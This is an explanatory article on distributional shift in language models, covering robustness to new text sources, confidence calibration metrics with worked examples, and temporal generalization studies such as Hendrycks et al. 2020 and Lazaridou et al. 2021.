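# Distributional shift in language models: robustness, calibration and temporal generalization

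## What distributional shift is and how its effects are measured

Distributional shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. A language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, translate or write code. For such a model, the difference may be in the source of the text, the task, the users or the date. Researchers measure how much worse the model performs and whether its confidence in its answers falls along with its accuracy.

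Ordinary testing cannot answer either question. Developers collect a set of examples, hold some out at random, train the model on the rest and score it on the held-out examples. Because the training and test examples come from the same source, a good score is evidence only of how the model will do on more examples from that source. According to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language processing, the field relied on random splits like this for decades, even though models with near-perfect scores on them can fail badly elsewhere.

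Once in use, a language model almost immediately encounters text that differs from its training data. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on the subject, gives the example of a translation system trained mostly on news articles that now has to translate social media comments. A person would consider this the same task, but the comments are more informal, so the system's score on unseen news articles is a poor guide to how well it will translate them.

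Distributional shift is more complicated for language models because they learn in stages. During pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, for a task or a style of answering. A few-shot prompt involves no training. The user puts some solved examples before the question to show what kind of answer should follow.

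### Changed inputs and changed answers

Covariate shift is a change in the kind of inputs a model receives ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input) while the correct way to label them stays the same. For example, a model might learn to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones using the work of professional critics, and then be used on reviews by the public, which differ in vocabulary, length and spelling but are judged favourable by the same standard. Hendrycks and colleagues measured cases of covariate shift in 2020. In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes, as it does for the question "Who is the prime minister?" when a new one takes office. This was one of the problems Lazaridou and colleagues studied in 2021 when they tested models on text from after the training period.

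In symbols, with x for the input and y for the right answer, the probability of meeting a given pair is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x). Covariate shift changes p(x), the mix of inputs, and leaves p(y|x), the rule that leads from input to answer, as it was. Concept shift changes the rule and leaves the inputs alone. (Names vary: the 2022 review calls a changed rule "label shift", a term the thesis keeps for a change in how common each answer is.)

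Changes in the inputs and changes in the correct answers call for different remedies. Training on a broad range of text helps with changed inputs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes language models as fairly resilient to mild changes in input, but with abrupt losses in performance when the text moves to another language or into dense jargon. More old text doesn't help when the correct answer has changed, for example because a country has a new prime minister. Watching for unusual questions doesn't help either, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns, inputs can look familiar while the conditions for predicting from them have changed.

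Sometimes a little context removes the problem. In an example from the 2022 review, "It doesn't run" is negative in a review of software but positive in a review of mascara, so naming the product makes the meaning clear. Adding a date to the prime minister question similarly makes clear which answer is correct, but the model still needs access to the fact.

### The part of a shift that nobody measures

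When developers have unlabelled examples of the new data, they can try to predict how much a model's performance will drop by giving extra weight to the training examples that resemble the new data. This works if the relationship between inputs and correct answers has stayed the same. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls that assumption very strong and, worse, untestable, so a system relying on it may fail silently.

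*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) splits a shift into an observed part, which a model's representation of the text captures, and an unobserved part, which it does not. Information can go unobserved because it was never in the text, such as who wrote it or who labelled it. For example, a slur that a minority has reclaimed may be an insult from one speaker and not from another. Information that is in the text and plain to a human reader can also be lost when the model turns the words into a limited set of numbers.

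Their test used MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and two altered versions, one that changes surface details such as the numbers and one that changes the reasoning required. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model of 2025, the standard adjustment gave an overly optimistic estimate on both versions, and the error was larger where the reasoning had changed. Lin and colleagues therefore add a penalty for whatever the adjustment may have missed, which turns the estimate into a worst case. A drawback is that someone has to decide how large the missing part might be. When they trained models against this worst case on two other datasets, a moderate penalty improved results on the new data, but a heavy enough one made them worse. The method's result is better read as a range of plausible outcomes than as a corrected estimate.

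### Out of distribution, relative to what?

Data is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. This distinction is much harder to apply to a model pretrained on much of the web than to one trained on a single labelled collection, because the pretraining data may include the "different source". *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that the drop in such a model's score may then reflect the distance between the test data and all the data the model was trained on, including in pretraining. A model can look robust simply because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the same model may still fail when the goal or the form of the interaction changes.

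Researchers often assume that their training and test data differ without checking. The 2022 review, which covered 449 papers, classified such experiments as "assumed shift". Their share had grown over the preceding years, and they were concentrated in work that tested pretrained models without further training. The reviewers suspected that the cause was the size and secrecy of the training datasets.

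One way around this is to build a model whose training data is fully known. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that they expected to contain no typing errors, so that typos were out-of-distribution for it. They also tested larger models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, with typos added to the questions. With errors in 5% of the words, scores fell from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano and from 66.7% to 51.0% for the older Llama 3.1 8B. Because the web is full of typos, these drops are better evidence that the larger models are sensitive to errors than that the errors were new to them.

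Another way is to keep pretraining fixed and measure only the shift from the fine-tuning data. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) did this with queries people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one period, user group or region, then compared each with a model that had the same pretraining but whose fine-tuning data covered the period, group or region under test. GPT-4o judged the answers. The mismatched model lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between user groups. Because each pair shared its pretraining, the difference comes from fine-tuning. These percentages compare the two sets of fine-tuning data but do not measure how bad the losing answers were.

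So anyone who describes text as out-of-distribution needs to specify whether they mean relative to the pretraining data or the fine-tuning data. Dates are the most reliable evidence that text is new to a model, since no model can have trained on a sentence before it was written, though new documents repeat a good deal of text from old ones.

### Measuring what the model gets wrong

The simplest measure of a shift's effect is the generalization gap, the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score. A model that gets 95% on familiar data and 85% on new data has a gap of 10 points. The gap alone can mislead, because a model that gets 80% and 75% has a smaller gap but does worse on both. According to the 2024 survey, some training techniques shrink the gap just by lowering the score on familiar data, so reports should include both scores.

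For plain text there is no single right answer to score, and researchers use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Take two texts of two tokens each, with the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came:

- familiar text, probabilities 1/2 and 1/8: exp((ln 2 + ln 8) / 2) = 4
- new text, probabilities 1/4 and 1/16: exp((ln 4 + ln 16) / 2) = 8

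A perplexity of 4 means the model predicted the text as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time, so lower is better. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if both models split text into the same tokens.

### Measuring confidence

A model's confidence may be the probability it computes for an answer or a number it writes when a user asks how confident it is. Calibration is agreement between that confidence and how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with 80% confidence, of which 80 should be correct.

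Researchers usually summarize calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighting each group by its size. A perfect score is zero. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put equal numbers of predictions in each group. ECE figures from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable.

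ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their confidence and found an average of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident overall, but most were underconfident on the easy question sets, and showing this required a separate measure. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, describe a more basic weakness, that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. If a model is right three times in four and gives every answer 75% confidence, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

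AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that the open models it tested, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families, had confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones well but a high expected calibration error (ECE).

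The Brier score measures both properties together. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model that always assigns a probability of 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and another 100 at 60%. Before a shift, 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are correct. After the shift, 70 and 50 are correct, but the model's confidence in each group stays the same.

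| | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |
| After, same confidences | 60% | 75% | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| After, confidences lowered to 70% and 50% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |

The ECE is 0.15 because confidence now differs from accuracy by 20 points for half the answers and by 10 points for the other half. AUROC is computed by comparing every right answer with every wrong one, counting ties as half. Before the shift there are 150 × 50 = 7,500 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 3,600 of them and ties in 3,300, so the AUROC is (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70. The same calculation after the shift gives 5,800 / 9,600, or about 0.60. The Brier score of 0.255 is slightly worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by giving every answer 50% confidence.

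Lowering the two confidences to the observed 70% and 50% brings ECE back to zero. Accuracy and AUROC don't change, because the answers and their ranking by confidence stay the same. This repair is a form of what Guo and colleagues call histogram binning, and it requires a sample of the new answers marked right or wrong. A repair fitted to old data may not hold up under shift. Ovadia and colleagues adjusted the confidence of image classifiers on familiar images and found that calibration error stayed low under slight distortion but rose significantly as the distortion grew. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration in some later image models decayed so slowly under shift that the lost accuracy was probably the bigger practical problem.

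A model can therefore lose accuracy and still report its confidence correctly, or it can fail at both. A clinic might act on any answer with at least 80% confidence and send the rest to a doctor. In the example, 10 of every 100 answers it acts on are wrong before the shift. If the confidences then drop to 70% and 50%, every answer goes to the doctor, which is expensive but safe. If they stay at 90% and 60%, the clinic still acts on the same share of answers and can't tell from the confidences that 30 of every 100 are now wrong.

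Users are not well placed to notice this. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that a model's own confidence was a much better guide to its accuracy than the judgments of people who read its explanations. On multiple-choice questions, those people mostly trusted the model too much. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants predicted over many rounds whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence. They learned to compensate for overconfidence, underconfidence and even a system that was more confident when it was wrong. But users can learn this only if they find out whether a series of answers was correct, and those who have learned to interpret a model's confidence on one kind of question may have to learn again after a shift.

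## Text from new sources: Hendrycks et al. 2020 and later tests

By 2020, pretrained Transformers (the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models) had come close to human scores on many standard language tests, but those tests drew their questions from the same sources as the training data. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested whether the models kept their advantage on text from other sources. They might not have, because a model can score well by learning accidental patterns in one dataset that are less likely to appear in text from another source.

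### Seven datasets and thirteen models

The researchers created distribution shifts from seven existing datasets. Some recorded where each text came from, so the researchers could train on one part and test on another. They split Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine, Amazon reviews by type of product, and a reading test by whether the article came from CNN or the Daily Mail. A test of whether one sentence follows from another contained phone calls, face-to-face conversations and letters. A test of how similar two sentences are in meaning contained news and captions. The researchers also paired SST-2, which contains short film reviews by experts, with IMDb, which contains full-length reviews by the public.

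The thirteen models were of three kinds. The first kind, bag-of-words, counts words and ignores their order. The second kind used ready-made word embeddings (word2vec or GloVe), which represent each word as a list of numbers. Some of these models averaged the lists, while others fed them to a network such as an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word and retains information from earlier words. The third kind was pretrained Transformers, including BERT in two sizes, ALBERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which is similar to BERT but was pretrained on more data.

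Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to know how models cope with an unforeseen change, so they gave the models no examples from the new source. With such examples, the experiment would have measured how well models adapt to a known change.

### How far the scores fell

The table compares an LSTM using word2vec with RoBERTa on five of the shifts. The first two rows give the correlation with human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100, and the others give accuracy in percent.

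| Training text | New text | LSTM, familiar → new | RoBERTa, familiar → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | Video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Headlines | Other news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| IMDb reviews | SST-2 reviews | 89.9 → 63.7 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| SST-2 reviews | IMDb reviews | 87.5 → 78.0 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| American restaurants | Japanese restaurants | 88.0 → 89.6 | 93.0 → 93.4 |

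The first row shows the paper's main comparison. The LSTM's score fell by 37 points, about half of its original score. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this decline as "over 35%", counting points rather than relative change. RoBERTa's score rose slightly, but it lost almost 16 points between headlines and other news sentences, so pretraining did not fully protect it from distributional shift.

Some of the shifts were too mild to distinguish the models. The LSTM did as well on Japanese restaurants as on American ones, so RoBERTa's steady score there is weak evidence of robustness. BERT Base, the smaller BERT, scored 81.4% on the telephone transcripts it was fine-tuned on, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face talk. The published scores for that dataset cover only pretrained models, so they don't show whether an older model would have done worse. On Amazon reviews, BERT generalized well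 between men's and women's clothing but poorly from baby clothing to music.

The generalization gap, the familiar score minus the new one, can also reflect differences in difficulty between the two tests. In the reading test, BERT Base lost 6.6 points when it went from CNN to Daily Mail articles and gained 3.6 points going the other way, apparently because the Daily Mail questions were harder. Holding the test fixed and changing the training data is more informative. On the Daily Mail questions, BERT Base scored 48.2% after training on the Daily Mail and 46.7% after training on CNN. The change of source therefore lowered the score by about 1.5 points, and most of the 6.6-point gap came from the difficulty of the questions. The caption result holds under the same comparison. On video captions, the LSTM scored 85.9 when it had trained on them and 38.3 when it hadn't.

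Model size made little difference to robustness. Larger models had shown smaller gaps in image recognition, but larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, could make robustness worse. When the text changed from CNN to Daily Mail articles, DistilBERT lost 10.2 points, while BERT Base lost 6.6. More varied pretraining data seemed to help, since RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large. That comparison is only suggestive, because RoBERTa also had more pretraining data and the two models differ in other ways.

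### Recognizing unfamiliar text

A classifier that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable can't usefully label a post about motorcycle parts, and it would do better to abstain. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also tested whether a model's confidence could be used to detect texts that didn't fit its task.

1. They trained each model on SST-2 and gave it new SST-2 reviews along with text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts, news sentences and picture captions.
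2. For each text, they recorded the highest probability the model gave to either label. With two labels this is at least 50%. A low value counted as a sign of unfamiliar text.
3. They set the alarm threshold so that 95% of the foreign texts fell below it.
4. They counted how many genuine film reviews fell below it too. This share is the false alarm rate at 95% recall.

A detector that raised alarms at random would flag 95% of all texts, so its false alarm rate would be 95%. Several older models did worse. On posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection covering subjects such as computer hardware and space, the bag-of-words and word-averaging models had false alarm rates of 100%. Given a random post and a random film review, the bag-of-words model was less confident about the post only 17% of the time, so an alarm based on low confidence would usually have flagged the review instead. Hendrycks and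 colleagues describe this failure as general among the older models, but their full results are more mixed. The LSTMs had false alarm rates of 90% and 94%, and the ConvNet, another type of network, had rates of 61% and 71%.

The pretrained models always beat chance. To catch 95% of foreign texts, the large BERT wrongly flagged 30.5% of genuine reviews, averaged over the five foreign datasets. That false alarm rate is still high, though the best older model's was 63.1%. RoBERTa, which held its accuracy best on new film reviews, averaged 43%, so good performance on new sources did not guarantee the best detection of unfamiliar ones.

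These texts from other sources were also very different from film reviews. A detector that flags a newsgroup post may miss a film review written in an unfamiliar style, which the model can still misclassify.

### Why pretraining might help

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that higher accuracy alone does not explain why pretrained models are more robust to new text. After training on IMDb film reviews, an LSTM with GloVe embeddings and BERT Base had similar accuracy on IMDb, at 91.3% and 91.8%. On SST-2, another set of film reviews, the LSTM dropped to 79.9% and BERT only to 87.6%, a gap of almost 8 points.

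The amount of text doesn't explain it either. BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens and GloVe from about 840 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the pretraining text matters, and perhaps also self-supervised training, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the text, without human labels. Their evidence for both ideas comes largely from image models. The absence of labels can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe also learns from unlabelled text. No experiment in the study changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed.

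### Challenges from later studies

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, used ten of the same models and the same two film-review datasets, but swapped the favourable and unfavourable labels on some of the training reviews. With 30% of labels flipped, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.7% and BERT Base's from 91.4% to 80.4%. The word2vec LSTM fell only from 86.3% to 82.9%, and a model that combined word2vec lists without an LSTM stayed close to 81%. Mishra and colleagues measured robustness by how steady a model's score remained, so the LSTMs counted as more robust, although RoBERTa was still the most accurate. The test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews and only the training labels were wrong, so the paper doesn't contradict the 2020 results, despite its title.

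In a larger study, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) compared over 350 models on 16 question-answering datasets. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, as the familiar source and the other 15 as new ones. Most models did worse on the new sources. Among fully fine-tuned models, the SQuAD score largely determined the score elsewhere, whatever the model's architecture. Training methods designed to increase robustness didn't help.

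Awadalla and colleagues tested only pretrained models, whereas the two film-review models that matched on IMDb and diverged on SST-2 were a pretrained model and one that had only ready-made word lists. This difference could explain why the results seem to conflict, if pretraining gives a model a large advantage on new text and the details of fine-tuning change little afterwards. Even when the relationship between performance on familiar and new text is predictable, a model can improve on both and still do better on the familiar text.

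Awadalla and colleagues looked for exceptions using effective robustness, which is a model's score on new text minus the score expected from its performance on familiar text. Suppose fine-tuned models that score 80 on SQuAD usually score 60 on new text. A model that scores 80 on SQuAD and 66 on new text has an effective robustness of 6 points. Models that answered from a prompt, with or without solved examples, scored higher on new text than expected. Fine-tuning eroded this advantage, and the effective robustness of GPT models fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

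Models that were more robust in this sense did not necessarily score higher on new text. The best fine-tuned model beat the best few-shot model by more than 10 points on SQuAD and scored about the same elsewhere. Model size again had little effect among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models. It may have mattered more for prompted models, since only the largest of them kept their advantage on one dataset of quiz-show questions.

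### Were the tests hard enough?

A different objection was that many supposedly new sources weren't very new. Seegmiller and Preum list *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, by Gupta and colleagues, among the works arguing that many out-of-distribution tests don't probe models enough. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how similar datasets were by comparing the average representation of each dataset's texts, on a scale where 100 means identical. SST and IMDb, the film-review pair used in 2020, scored 85. IMDb was also hardly a challenge for a model trained on Amazon reviews, which got 91% on Amazon and 93% on IMDb.

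BOSS, a benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, covers 20 datasets across five tasks, such as detecting toxic comments and finding names in text. Each task has one large, varied training set and three test sets from different sources. Yuan and colleagues favoured test sets that were unlike the training data and on which a trained model did badly.

On these harder tests, scores on familiar and new text still rose together in most pairs, but not all. In question answering, the score on new text rose slowly at first and then quickly. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, it often fell before it rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts, such as counting the words two sentences share, and only later learn the task. For one set of toxic comments altered to fool a classifier, models that scored better on ordinary comments consistently scored worse on the altered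 ones.

The benchmark also gave prompting a clearer win than it had in 2022. These are the accuracy scores for judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral:

| | Amazon reviews (familiar) | Sentences written to be difficult | Tweets | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned T5 | 90.9% | 47.4% | 49.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no examples | 85.6% | 74.5% | 68.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Amazon examples | 87.8% | 77.2% | 65.3% | 75.1% |

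Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a Google model, on the Amazon reviews. It scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on familiar text, but GPT-3.5 Turbo matched or outscored it on text from every other source. In finding names, however, the fine-tuned model still did better on social media posts, scoring 45% to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 35%.

The table probably exaggerates the difference. Yuan and colleagues chose the test sets partly because a fine-tuned T5 had failed on them, which puts T5 at a disadvantage against any model not used in the selection. They also warn that GPT-3.5 Turbo's pretraining data may have included some of the test sets, so a high score could come from memorization.

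### Shifts in what users ask

Benchmarks like these combine datasets that researchers collected for other purposes. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) instead used real prompts to compare models whose fine-tuning data covered the period, user group or place under test with models whose data did not. They set up 192 shifts and fine-tuned 81 models on the mismatched data. Users were grouped by date of first appearance and number of prompts per day, and the nine places included California, Paris and Tokyo.

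| What differed | Mismatched model lost | Won | Tied | Similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

The paper also gives the user-group figure as 88%. The last column shows MAUVE scores, and random samples of the same prompts scored 0.96. The headline figure of 73% is the average of the three loss rates, not a fall in accuracy.

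The effect of time was modest. Excluding ties, the model with newer data won about 54% of the comparisons, though its advantage tended to grow as the other model's data got older. One model trained on the first four periods won 30% of its comparisons and lost 53% against a model whose data extended four periods later. The newer model's data also included the early periods, and this overlap may be why the results were closer than those for groups and places.

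The result for user groups is harder to explain. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the mismatched model almost never won. Seegmiller and Preum report no comparison between models trained on two random samples, which would show how often a model loses when there is no shift. Some heavy users also sent the same template repeatedly with small changes. If the matched model's training data contained near-copies of a test prompt, they gave it an advantage that had little to do with adapting to a group of users.

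The findings are also limited because the models were far smaller than leading systems and a single AI model judged every comparison. Seegmiller and Preum restricted the data to English, but one of their examples from Paris is in French, so language may explain part of the difference between places.

### Consistency in the strongest current models

Developers of the leading models of late 2026 seldom disclose enough about the training data for anyone to repeat the 2020 design. A narrower test is whether a model that answers a question correctly does so again when the question is repeated or slightly changed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form groups of four. Three prompts in each group change the wording, objects or layout of the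 first, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 86%, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Part of this fall is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent tries all right only about 89% of the time. Images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

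The exam is relevant to robustness because a small change to a question shouldn't change whether a model can answer it. But it doesn't measure a shift away from the training data. Although Kelly and colleagues wrote new prompts to keep them out of that data, a new prompt can still be of a very familiar kind. And if a model makes an error on its second try at an identical prompt, a change in the input can't be the cause. They also kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four tries, so the scores are probably lower than the models would get on easy questions in general.

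## Text from after the training period: Lazaridou et al. 2021 and later tests

A text's date is the surest sign that it is new to a model, but most tests of language models in 2021 ignored dates. For example, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on web pages from 2016 to 2019 and tested it partly on question sets published between 2014 and 2017. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured how much such tests overestimate a model's performance on later text.

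### A stale model and a current one

The DeepMind researchers trained two models of the same design, each with 287 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The stale model learned from documents dated up to September 2017. The control model learned from the same amount of text, taken from the most recent documents up to the end of 2019. The researchers then tested how well both models predicted the same 24,000 documents, 1,000 from each month of 2018 and 2019, which they had kept out of the control model's training data.

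The difference between the two models' perplexities in a given month is informative because both are tested on the same documents. The stale model's perplexity alone would show little, since some months have longer documents, which raise perplexity however recent the training data is. The two models split text into different tokens, so the researchers computed perplexity over whole words.

| Test text, 2018–2019 | Stale model | Control model | Stale model worse by | Share of control's training data from 2018–2019 |
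|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 22.45 | 21.11 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Larger news collection | 21.33 | 18.38 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Abstracts of arXiv papers | 23.07 | 21.38 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

In the first row, the stale model typically gave the actual next word about 6% less probability than the control did. The loss is more than twice as large for the larger news collection, but its control also had a bigger advantage, because over a third of that control's training data came from the test period, compared with 6% for WMT. The larger loss therefore doesn't mean that the news in that collection changed more than twice as fast.

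The stale model fell further behind over time on all three collections. Lazaridou and colleagues found the same pattern when they used earlier test years and when they moved the end of training back in six-month steps to September 2012. They also found it in German, where the stale model was 15% worse.

### Names, numbers and new words

In the WMT results, predictions of names and numbers deteriorated fastest, but common nouns, the most frequent type of word, contributed most to the overall decline. The stale model did badly on politicians whose roles had changed, such as Bolsonaro and Pompeo, and on terms whose place in public debate had changed, such as "MeToo". Its performance also declined faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle.

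Lazaridou and colleagues then picked out 287 new words. Each appeared at least 50 times in the test documents and either never appeared in the stale model's training data or was at least five times rarer there. They included "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The stale model's perplexity on these words was 110, compared with 22 for all words.

| Mention of a new word in a document | Stale model's perplexity |
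|---|---|
| First | 695 |
| Second, with the first still in context | 76 |
| Second, with the first no longer in context | 2,719 |

The context is the preceding text that the model can use when it predicts the next word. The model can copy a first mention that is still in the context, but one that has dropped out is no help, because reading a word doesn't change the model's parameters. A first mention can drop out only in a long document, so the first and last figures cover different words in different articles. The higher last figure therefore doesn't show that an earlier mention does harm.

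### What a document in the prompt can repair

Because users mostly care about answers and perplexity covers every word, the researchers also tested question answering. They wrote 438 questions of the form "Who is the prime minister of Canada in June 2019?", covering 22 government roles. They pretrained models on news up to each year from 2012 to 2019, fine-tuned them all on the same kind of question about 2011, and asked them about 2019. Accuracy was substantially lower for models whose pretraining data ended longer before 2019.

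Reading comprehension gave a different result. The model received a news article from 2009 and a question whose answer was in the article. A model trained on news up to the end of 2008 and one trained up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. This was an easier test than the one about office-holders, since the older model was only a year behind. Still, the explanation that a model can copy from its context something it never learned is convincing, and it matches the new-word result.

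With a search tool, a model can read the name of a current office-holder in an article instead of recalling it, but only if it searches. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on Python library functions, some of which change between versions. They argue that a coding agent looks up documentation only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, and that code written for an old version often still runs, so nothing prompts a search. They didn't test this on agents with tools. Describing the required function in the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but naming the library version didn't improve it.

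Search also doesn't establish which document to trust. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines that had changed between editions. They tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with two search-based agent systems. On current guidelines, the effect of search ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of almost 6. On superseded guidelines, the gains were larger, up to 14 points. In one failure, the system found the right guideline but also retrieved other web pages, and the model answered incorrectly. Guan and colleagues blame conflicts between the documents.

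### Larger models and continual updates

Making models larger was the main way to improve performance in 2021, so Lazaridou and colleagues trained a stale model with 448 million parameters, about 60% more. Its perplexity was 5.5% better, but it fell behind the control at the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller control outperformed it.

A 60% increase in model size is small by later standards. Cipollone and colleagues compared Qwen3.5 models with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters. The larger models scored higher, but all three models' scores fell at almost the same rate as the library versions got newer. Evidence on newer generations of models is mixed. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap between changed and unchanged functions. On FreshBench, a set of dated tests summarized in *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), newer models were more capable but often declined faster on later material.

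The other remedy in 2021 was to keep training the model while it was in use. The stale model read the test documents in order of date. After each document had counted towards its score, the researchers adjusted the parameters to make that document more predictable:

new parameters = old parameters − α × (gradient of the loss on the document)

The loss is the negative log probability of the text, the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The researchers also tried updating only the token embeddings or only the biases (constants that the network adds at each layer).

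| What the updates changed | WMT news | Larger news collection | arXiv abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.45 | 21.33 | 23.07 |
| Embeddings (52 million parameters) | 22.32 | 21.21 | 22.27 |
| Biases (198,000 parameters) | 22.16 | 20.96 | 21.24 |
| All parameters | 22.17 | 20.72 | 20.98 |
| Control model, for comparison | 21.11 | 18.38 | 21.38 |

Updating only the biases, less than 0.1% of the parameters, worked nearly as well as updating all of them. On abstracts, updating all the parameters made the stale model better than the control, and about a week's worth of new papers was enough. On news, it closed only part of the gap. The gain was larger than average on new words, where it mattered most, with perplexity falling by 40%, from 110 to 66.

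The updates slowed the decline but did not stop it on news. They also caused catastrophic forgetting, in which the updated model did worse than the original on text from 2017 and earlier, and the gap was larger for older text. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tried another approach in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, training models on text together with its date. This improved recall of facts from the training period and calibration on later facts, and it made the models more efficient to update with new data.

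Lazaridou and colleagues anticipated the objection that all this is obvious. They agreed that it's no surprise that the world and language change, but replied that developers still trained and tested models as if they didn't, and so overestimated the models' abilities, especially on factual knowledge. The reply is fair, though it defends the testing method more than the main result. The less predictable findings were that a larger model's performance declined just as fast and that reading comprehension barely suffered.

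### Updating on the whole web

The 2021 updates each used a single kind of text. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used 114 snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024, collected by the public archive Common Crawl. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the first snapshot and then on each later one in turn, a method called continued pretraining. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart.

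Training only on the newest snapshot caused substantial forgetting. Perplexity on text from earlier months was about 8% worse than for a model trained on all the months together. Replay, in which half of each month's training text came from earlier snapshots, reduced this forgetting. With replay and a learning rate that decreased over the years, the model matched the retrained series on general web text. It used 440 billion tokens in total, compared with 1.16 trillion for the series, and so needed 2.6 times less computation.

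The right amount of old text to replay during training depended on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics questions and with the documentation of NumPy, a software library released in 1995. It hurt performance on the programming site Stack Overflow and on PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because much of the replayed text was older than the library. Li and colleagues found no method that beat retraining on every test.

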